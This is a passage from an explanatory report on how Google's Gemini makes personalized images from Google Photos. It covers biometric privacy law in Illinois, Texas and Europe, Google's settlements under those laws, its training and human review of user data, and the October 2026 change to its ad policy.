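| Deadline for deletion | When the purpose ends or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever is first | A reasonable time, at most one year after the purpose ends |
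| Who can sue | Anyone whose rights the company violated | Only the state attorney general |
| Penalty per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if higher | Up to $25,000 |

Both laws apply when software measures Tom's face, which Google Photos does when it makes the face model. Neither law forbids Maya to draw Tom or keep his photo. Both also cover fingerprints, voiceprints and eye scans.

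Companies have had little success in court arguing that Illinois's biometric privacy law exempts face models made from photos. The law's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, and its definition of biometric information excludes information derived from them. But Biometric Update reported that a federal judge, in a case against the identity-checking company Onfido, decided that the law covers face data taken from photos.

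Illinois limited the damages in 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's face data without consent, using the same method, now owes that person at most one payment. The potential cost therefore depends on the number of people, not the number of photos. If a free user's library in Illinois contained face models of 40 residents who had never agreed, the damages could reach $40,000 for negligence or $200,000 for recklessness.

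Texas loosened its biometric law for AI on 1 January 2026. It no longer applies to biometric data involved in developing or offering an AI system, unless someone uses the system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". This change probably helps Nano Banana more than Google Photos. An image model can copy the look of a face from a reference photo without identifying the person, but when Google Photos finds every picture of Tom, it comes very close to identifying a specific individual.

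### Google's settlements in both states

Google has already paid to settle face-data claims in both states. In Illinois, a group of lawsuits known as *Rivera v. Google* accused the company of making face models in Google Photos without notice or written consent. A Cook County judge gave final approval to a $100 million settlement on 28 September 2022, according to *$100 Million Google Photos Settlement* (2023), a notice from Bursor & Fisher, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

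The settlement covered Illinois residents who appeared in a photo uploaded to Google Photos between 1 May 2015 and 25 April 2022, according to 9to5Google's *Google Photos face grouping has a new retention policy*. They didn't need a Google account, so the money was for people in the photos, like Tom, as well as users like Maya.

The estimated payment per person fell as the number of claims rose. IAPP's *Google to pay settlement to Illinois residents for BIPA violations* (2022) put it at $154 for about 420,000 people, and OECD's *Google Settles Illinois Biometric Privacy Lawsuit Over AI Face Recognition* (2023) put it at about $95 for more than 687,000. Both estimates total about $65 million, and legal fees and administration presumably took most of the rest of the settlement.

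Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Google in October 2022. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans’ biometric data* (2022), he accused the company of storing the face geometry of anyone in an uploaded photo, including people in the background. JURIST's *Texas AG sues Google over collection of facial and vocal recognition data* (2022) quotes Paxton's complaint that "the three-year-olds, the bystanders, and grandma never consented". This is the same argument as the one about Maya's library.

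In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, and it had signed the agreement by 31 October, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Finalizes Historic Settlement with Google* (2025). The sum settled claims about face data, location tracking and private browsing, and the state didn't say how much was for face data. Meta's settlement with Texas is a better guide to the cost of settling a claim about face data alone. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years after the Texas Attorney General accused it of running facial recognition on people in Facebook photos without their consent.

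Neither of Google's settlements established that Face Groups was illegal. Google spokesperson José Castañeda said the Texas agreement settled "old claims", according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Google added that the agreement didn't require new product changes.

### Why Gemini can't connect to Google Photos there

Google has not publicly explained the block in Illinois and Texas. Its help page lists "United States (except some regions)" among the places where users can connect the two services, without giving a reason. Engadget attributed the block to state privacy laws but didn't quote Google as saying so.

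Google was just as vague about an earlier case. In 2025, users in Texas and Illinois couldn't edit pictures in Google Photos by describing the changes they wanted, or use its question-answering feature, Ask Photos. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that Google confirmed the editing feature was unavailable there and said it was working out how to offer Ask Photos to more people. The article suggests that the settlements are the most likely reason, though it gives the Illinois figure as $200 million, twice the actual amount.

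Biometric law is still the likely reason. The blocked features all require Face Groups, and they are missing in the two states where Google paid large settlements over face data. Users there can still upload a photo to Gemini by hand, which doesn't require Google to sort the faces in a library.

It is less clear which part of the laws causes the problem. 9to5Google's *Google confirms 'Ask Photos' isn't available in some states* points to consent, since the people in a photo are often not the user who accepted Google's terms. Frank Fagan, a law professor quoted in PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal* (2025), emphasized limits on storing face data and speculated that Google might be training Gemini on edited photos and keeping copies longer than Texas allows.

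Consent seems a better explanation than storage. Google can solve a storage problem by deleting data sooner, and under a policy it published in 2022, it deletes a face model when the user deletes the photo or turns off Face Groups. But it can't solve the consent problem alone, because it has no practical way to get signed consent from everyone in a user's photos, such as the guests at a wedding.

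It is unclear whether Face Groups is available in the two states. According to 9to5Google, Google has said it isn't, but the same article mentions users there who had it turned on. If Google still makes face models in Illinois, the face scan alone can't explain the block. Google may be avoiding new uses of data that has already cost it a lot of money.

A lawsuit against Apple could clarify the Illinois law. Apple's Photos app also groups pictures by face, and Apple agrees that it didn't give Illinois users notice or get their written consent. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge refused to end most of the case (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). The judge left open whether Apple's "faceprints", lists of 128 numbers, count as scans of face geometry and whether they can identify a person. If a court decides that faceprints aren't such scans,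 Google would have a good argument that its face models aren't either.

AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) describes the case as a $32.5 billion lawsuit, which would be 6.5 million violations at $5,000 each.

The block also does a poor job of protecting the people in the photos, whom the laws cover, because it seems to depend on where the user is. If Maya lives in Ohio and her cousin lives in Chicago, Maya can connect her photo library and ask for a picture of them both. The cousin may have no claim, because Illinois courts generally apply the state's laws only to events that happen mainly in Illinois.

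Similar claims are now reaching courts elsewhere. In June 2026, Virginia residents sued Google in California, alleging that its Nest cameras store the faceprints of passersby without consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. By October, the court had combined three such suits into one, according to *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, the consent of third parties could matter well beyond Illinois and Texas.

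### Europe

The help page's list of places where users can connect Google Photos to Gemini does not include any EU country, Britain or Switzerland. Google has not publicly given a legal reason for leaving out Europe, and heise's April report cites no explanation from the company.

The Next Web suggests that privacy law is the reason, which is plausible. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a company that relies on consent needs it for each purpose. A user's agreement in January to connect Google Photos for better answers would be a weak basis for making pictures in April. Google could try to justify some of the processing on other grounds, such as providing a service the user asked for.

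That would be harder for faces. Under the GDPR, a photo counts as biometric data only when software processes it to identify someone. The law then forbids the processing unless an exception applies, such as that person's explicit consent. Maya would be exempt because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities. The exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for those activities, so Google would still need a legal basis for processing Tom's face.

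However, the text of the law can't be the whole explanation, because Google's list includes Brazil, whose data protection law resembles the GDPR and also treats biometric data as sensitive. The penalties differ far more than the text does. Brazil caps fines at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per violation, while the EU can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, the maximum would be about $14 billion.

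In its April round-up of Gemini news, Google (2026) excluded South Korea, Australia and Nigeria, as well as the European countries, from an international rollout to subscribers. Privacy law may therefore not be the only obstacle.

### Google's rules on pictures of real people

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which covers the Gemini app, forbids users to create sexual content involving children, intimate images of people without their consent, and pornography. It also forbids impersonating someone, living or dead, to deceive. A claymation picture of Tom breaks none of these rules, but a realistic picture of him taking a bribe would break the rule against impersonation if a user passed it off as genuine.

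The policy also bans violating other people's privacy, for example by using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent". So the policy doesn't require Maya to ask for Tom's consent where the law doesn't require it.

Google used to be stricter about depicting people. When it restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, after a pause over historically inaccurate pictures, it ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and all depictions of minors. By April 2026, it was suggesting prompts about "me and my family". Users of the personalized feature must be adults, but their images can include children, whom most parents would probably want in a family portrait.

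The published trials of personalized images used harmless prompts, so they don't show how well Google's filters enforce these rules. There is some reason for concern, because WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn uploaded photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. In WIRED's own limited tests, simple prompts were enough to do this. Such pictures can humiliate someone even if they aren't explicit enough for a filter to block.

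Connecting Google Photos probably adds little to the danger from a determined abuser, who would upload a photo anyway. It could matter more for impulsive misuse, such as a teenager on a parent's phone asking for an embarrassing picture of a sibling, because the labeled photos are already there. Since May 2025, US federal law has made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. This law gives the person pictured a remedy once someone publishes an intimate image, but not for a picture that is merely embarrassing.

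## Use of the data for training and advertising

Google's rules allow it to train its AI models on a picture that Gemini makes of Maya's family, but Google says it doesn't train "directly" on the photos Gemini used to make that picture. Google has used the same qualifier for advertising since October 2026. It may choose ads using what it learns through Search from a person's email and photos, but says it won't base ads "directly" on the inbox or photo library.

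### What Google trains on

The most detailed version of the training rule is on the June help page about connected apps. Google says there that Gemini doesn't train generative AI models directly on a user's Gmail inbox, Drive, Calendar or other Workspace apps, or on "imagery or audio" from the user's Google Photos library. It does train them on:

- the user's prompts;
- Gemini's responses and suggestions;
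- summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini took from relevant emails, files and media to answer a prompt;
- "generated media", which would include pictures;
- information about how the models produced a response.

Google's January descriptions of the training data were shorter. Woodward mentioned only "limited info, like specific prompts in Gemini and the model's responses". Venkatachary's paper that month added summaries, excerpts and inferences, but not generated media. Google may have trained on all of these from the start and described them more fully later.

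The word "directly" does exclude a lot of data. If Maya has 40,000 emails and Gemini reads fourteen campsite confirmations to make her picture, that request doesn't add the other 39,986 emails to the training data, whereas training directly on her inbox could use them all.

For the emails Gemini does read, her privacy depends on how well Google filters the results. In Woodward's minivan story, Gemini's reply contained the license plate number, and Google trains on replies, so only the filter keeps the number out of the training data. Woodward wrote that Google filters or obfuscates personal data before training. According to the more cautiously worded June help page, Google takes steps to "reduce" personal information or applies techniques such as differential privacy, unless it is using the data to address abuse or harm.

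Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible result,

P(result with Maya's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Maya's data)

where the developer chooses ε (epsilon). Suppose a model trained without Maya's data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing her license plate number. If ε is 1, adding her data can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ε is 10, the limit is about 2.2%, which is much weaker protection. Google gives no value for ε on the help page. It also presents differential privacy as an alternative to reducing personal information, so some data may get only the reduction.

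### An email too short to summarize

Suppose Maya's father writes, "Scan was clear. Back at the lake in July!" Maya later asks Gemini for a picture of the family's summer, and Gemini finds the email. The email is so short that there is almost nothing to condense, and Google concedes that in such cases the summary may be the email itself.

Google can then train on the text of the email, except for what the filter removes. A filter that looks for names, addresses and phone numbers would remove nothing from this email, so the medical news would stay in.

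Most people would probably take Google's promise not to train on the inbox to cover each email in it. On that reading, training on a passage that Gemini needed for an answer breaks the promise. Google could reply that it has trained only on that passage and not on the inbox, which is true if "inbox" means the whole collection.

Longer emails raise the same problem, because Google also trains on excerpts. An excerpt is normally a word-for-word copy of part of a text, so the training data can include sentences written by the user or by people who emailed them. The word "directly" therefore describes how the text gets into the training data, without guaranteeing that it stays out.

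### A picture of the user's family

Google's privacy notice lists images among the Gemini-generated content that Google collects. Google says it uses this data to improve its services, including the AI models behind them. The help page also mentions "generated media", so Google can almost certainly train on the claymation image of Maya's family.

Training on a generated image exposes more of the original photos in some styles than in others. A stranger would have trouble matching a clay Tom with an exaggerated nose to the real Tom. A realistic portrait is supposed to preserve his face, so training on it comes close to training on the original photo.

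Personal information is also harder to filter from pictures than from text. Software can delete a person's name from a sentence and leave the rest usable, but a portrait is of little use without the face. Google doesn't explain how it reduces personal information in generated pictures. It might discard pictures with recognizable faces, or use them only to learn which results people like.

A future model probably won't reproduce this portrait, since image models mostly copy pictures that appear many times in their training data. Google again leaves it to Maya to get Tom's consent, asking users in its privacy notice to get permission before using other people's faces in Gemini.

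Tom's photo has less protection if Maya uploads it by hand. Google says that when Keep Activity is on, it uses photos uploaded from a gallery app to improve its services, with help from human reviewers. The promise about "imagery" in the photo library doesn't cover these uploads.

| How Gemini gets Tom's photo | Can Google train on the photo? | Can Google train on the new picture? |
|---|---|---|
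| Gemini finds it in connected Google Photos | Not "directly" | Yes |
| Maya uploads it with Keep Activity on | Yes | Yes |
| Maya uploads it with Keep Activity off and sends no feedback | No | No |

Users in Illinois and Texas have to upload photos by hand, so Google can train on the photos themselves unless those users turn Keep Activity off. It is unclear whether Google also treats a photo as an upload when a user picks a different reference photo with the "+" button.

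### Human review and deletion

Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

According to the June help page, a reviewer may see media generated from a user's photo library, but normally not the library photos themselves. In Maya's case, a reviewer may see the claymation picture without the reference photo. Before an outside reviewer sees a chat, Google separates it from the user's account and reduces the personal information in it. A realistic portrait would presumably still show the family's faces, since it would be hard to judge the picture without them.

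Google makes exceptions for abuse and for feedback. If a user submits feedback, reviewers may also look at some of the user's Gmail inbox or photo library. In January, Woodward asked users to give over-personalized responses a "thumbs down". A parent who did so after getting an unwanted golf bag could let a reviewer see family photos from the golf course. Typing "I don't like golf" into the chat corrects Gemini without sending feedback.

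How long Google keeps a picture depends on the user's settings and on whether a reviewer has seen it.

| Material | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved chats, including generated pictures | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion |
| Chats that a reviewer has seen | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Feedback that a reviewer has seen, with the related chats | Up to three years |
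| Temporary chats and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours, unless the user sends feedback |

Suppose Maya makes a portrait in July 2026, a reviewer sees it in August, and she deletes the chat in September. Google can still keep the reviewed copy until 2029. She can't find or delete the copy herself because it is no longer linked to her account.

If no reviewer has seen the chat, deleting it prevents Google from using it in future training. Disconnecting Google Photos or deleting the reference photo doesn't prevent this, because the portrait stays in her Gemini activity.

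### Can a user have the feature and refuse training?

In March, before Personal Intelligence worked with images, Google required users to have Keep Activity on to use it. That requirement almost certainly still applies. According to Google's privacy page of 26 October, Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and a few similar Android functions work with Keep Activity off, while "other Connected Apps like Google Workspace" do not. The page doesn't name Google Photos, so Photos isn't one of the exceptions.

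The Keep Activity setting also controls whether Google can train on the user's saved activity. If the user turns it off, Google doesn't train on their future chats unless they send feedback, but they can't make personalized images. So there is no documented way to use the feature and refuse training.

Google doesn't train on temporary chats, but they aren't personalized. The privacy notice makes no exception for subscribers to Google's paid AI plans. Work accounts may have different terms, but they can't use Personal Intelligence.

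Google could presumably let users save their activity for personalized pictures without having it used for training. It already offers this choice for audio. It can save recordings and screen shares from Gemini Live, the app's voice mode, to a user's activity, but doesn't use them to improve its services unless the user turns that on. Google could argue that Gemini needs saved chats to remember what a user likes, but this would only explain why the app has to save activity, not why Google has to train on it.

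Until then, Maya can reduce the risk by deleting each chat once she has downloaded the picture, though a reviewer may see the chat before she deletes it. She could also turn Keep Activity off, upload the family's photos and type "camping" herself. Google then won't train on the photos or the picture, as long as she sends no feedback.

### The policy change of 16 October 2026

Google changed its rules on advertising in the version of its *Privacy Policy* that took effect on 16 October 2026. Sood reported the change a week later. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes the old and new versions of the main sentence. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an analysis by a community based in Taiwan, describes two other changes.

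| Subject | Before 16 October | Since 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Ads based on Drive, Gmail and Photos | Google promised not to show "personalized ads based on your content" from these three services | The same promise, "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to Google services with personalized ads |
| Use of the data by Search | Not mentioned | Search may process some of the data a user lets it access to personalize content, including ads |
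| General basis for ads | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |

The old promise had no exceptions. In early 2025, Google was similarly firm about the Gemini features in Google Photos, saying on one page that personal data in Photos was "never used for ads" and that it didn't train generative AI models outside Photos on that data.

Google scanned free Gmail accounts to target ads until 2017, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). TechSpot believes the October wording is the first since then to let inbox content influence ads, even indirectly.

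In a statement that Ars Technica published on 23 October, Google replied that connecting apps is entirely opt-in. It denied basing ads "directly" on anyone's inbox or photo library, and said it would keep choosing them by such things as what a person searches for, what the answer is about and what that person is interested in.

The Search help page says Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from a person's email and photos to personalize their experience. It adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads." The page Google had in April covered training and human review but not ads.

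In the policy's example, someone asks Search about a hotel booking, and Search uses details from the confirmation email to suggest things to do nearby. The person could then see an ad for a boat trip near the hotel. Google could truthfully say that it based the ad on a summary such as "staying by the lake in July" and not on the email, but the person will hardly notice the difference.

Two of Google's other limits probably matter more. Advertisers don't get access to the inbox or photo library, and Google says it doesn't use sensitive categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation to personalize ads. If Google keeps to that, the father's scan shouldn't lead to ads for medical treatment, though his mention of the lake could still lead to ads for boat trips.

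### What the change means for people who make pictures

Gemini and Search have separate lists of connected apps. They are easy to confuse because Gemini's list includes an entry called "Search services", which lets Gemini read the user's Search data. That entry doesn't give Search access to the user's photos, which the user connects separately in the settings for Search.

If Maya has connected Google Photos only to Gemini, Google may train on her family portrait, but it states on its privacy page, "Your Gemini Apps chats are not being used to show you ads." Google said the same in August and kept the sentence in the version of 26 October, ten days after the policy change. It also promises to tell users clearly if this changes. Shah (2026) likewise concludes in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* that Google doesn't use this data from Gemini for ads.

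Suppose Tom has connected his photo library to both Gemini and Search. The Search connection also covers AI Mode, Discover (Google's feed of recommended articles), Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. If he asks AI Mode for weekend ideas, it may infer from his photos that the family likes camping, and Google may use that inference to show him ads for tents.

| | Maya: Photos connected to Gemini only | Tom: Photos connected to Gemini and Search |
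|---|---|---|
| Personalized pictures in Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| Google can train on the pictures | Yes | Yes |
| Google can use Gemini chats to choose ads | No | No |
| Google can use information from the photos to choose ads | No | Yes, through Search |

If Tom has also made a camping picture in Gemini, that picture didn't cause the tent ads, according to Google. The picture and the ads would both come from the same photos, but through different services.

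Ghedin writes that anything shared with Gemini or AI Mode can be used to personalize ads. This is right about AI Mode but contradicts Google's current statement about Gemini.

When Gemini passes data to another Google service, such as Maps for directions, that service handles it under Google's general privacy policy. If a user adds a product to a Google shopping cart from Gemini, Google saves the order data to Google Wallet and may use it for ads, depending on the user's settings. Making a family portrait involves neither, but asking Gemini where to buy the tent in the picture could lead to both.

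Google doesn't say on its privacy pages whether the Gemini app carries ads, and it could show ads there without breaking its promise not to choose them from chats. The app probably had no ads in the autumn, since TechSpot reported in October that Google was testing ads in AI Mode for people who use Personal Intelligence, and mentioned no such test in Gemini. But that could change, as it did in AI Mode, which Google said in March would stay free of ads for those users for the time being.

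### Can users opt out of the ads?

Press reports appear to disagree about whether users can opt out. Sattelberg (2026) wrote in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that "you can't opt out with disabling Personal Intelligence", while Sood, Shah and TechSpot explain how to opt out.

Sattelberg probably meant to write "without" instead of "with". The sentence makes more sense that way, and the article's headline says the ads apply "if Personal Intelligence is enabled". With that correction, the reports agree that disconnecting the apps works.

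To opt out, a user opens the Google Account settings, finds the page for personalized recommendations in Search services and disconnects Google Workspace and Google Photos under "Connected Content Apps". According to Shah, this doesn't affect Gemini's connections, so Tom could stop Search from using his photos and keep making pictures of his family.

Disconnecting the apps only stops Search from taking new data from them. Google warns users as they disconnect that it can still use data it has already collected, including for ads. To prevent that, Tom would also have to delete the data from his Search Services History.

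Users can also turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's page for ad settings. TechSpot notes that this doesn't necessarily stop the connected apps from supplying data to Google's AI features. This option would suit someone who likes personalized answers from Search but doesn't want personalized ads.

Tom can therefore refuse the ads and keep the pictures, but he would lose the feature if he refused training on the pictures.

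### Regulators and lawsuits

By 1 November, *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* had found no public response to the October change from data protection authorities or advocacy groups. The published criticism came from journalists.

In November 2025, before Personal Intelligence was released, a plaintiff named Thele sued Google in California, alleging that it had turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent. Such a claim would be harder to make about personalized images, because users have to connect their apps themselves.

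A case about the October change would more likely depend on whether the word "directly" misleads people. In 2011, Google settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over Buzz, a social network it had launched through Gmail. The commission had accused Google of breaking its privacy promises by using Gmail users' information for a new purpose. The settlement forbids Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices and lasts 20 years, so it still applies.

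Google's best defense would be that its help pages disclose the use of summaries, excerpts and inferences, and even the case of the short email. A critic could answer that far more people read the short promise than the help page that qualifies it.

### Do users pay with their data?

A common complaint about free services is that users pay for them with their data. For personalized images, the argument needs four premises:

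1. Google doesn't charge money for the feature.
2. People who use it give Google data that it wouldn't otherwise have.
3. Google profits from that data.
4. Google requires the data in return for the feature.

The first premise is true of the version that Sharon announced, up to the usage limit.

The second is partly true. Google already stored Maya's emails and photos, so connecting them gives it no new files. It does get her prompts and corrections, the pictures, and permission to draw inferences from her files and train on them. If she tells Gemini that her family prefers board games to camping, Google learns something it could not have learned from the receipts in her inbox.

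The third premise is plausible for training, since Google says it uses the data to improve its services and it sells subscriptions to some of them. Nobody outside Google can say how much one user's pictures are worth, and they may be worth very little. For advertising, the premise is false for Maya if Google follows its current rules. It may be true for Tom, but the advertising data comes from his use of Search, and he could make the same pictures without that connection.

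The fourth is true of training, because the feature doesn't work with Keep Activity off. But paying subscribers have to leave that setting on too. Someone on the $4.99 Plus plan gets no exemption from training, so the data can't be a substitute for the subscription fee.

Everyone who uses the feature with the required settings, including paying subscribers, lets Google train on the results. The usual complaint that free users give Google data instead of money is therefore wrong.

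The comparison with payment also makes the exchange sound clearer than it is. A Plus subscriber knows the plan costs $4.99 a month, but neither that subscriber nor Maya can find out which of their pictures Google has trained on.
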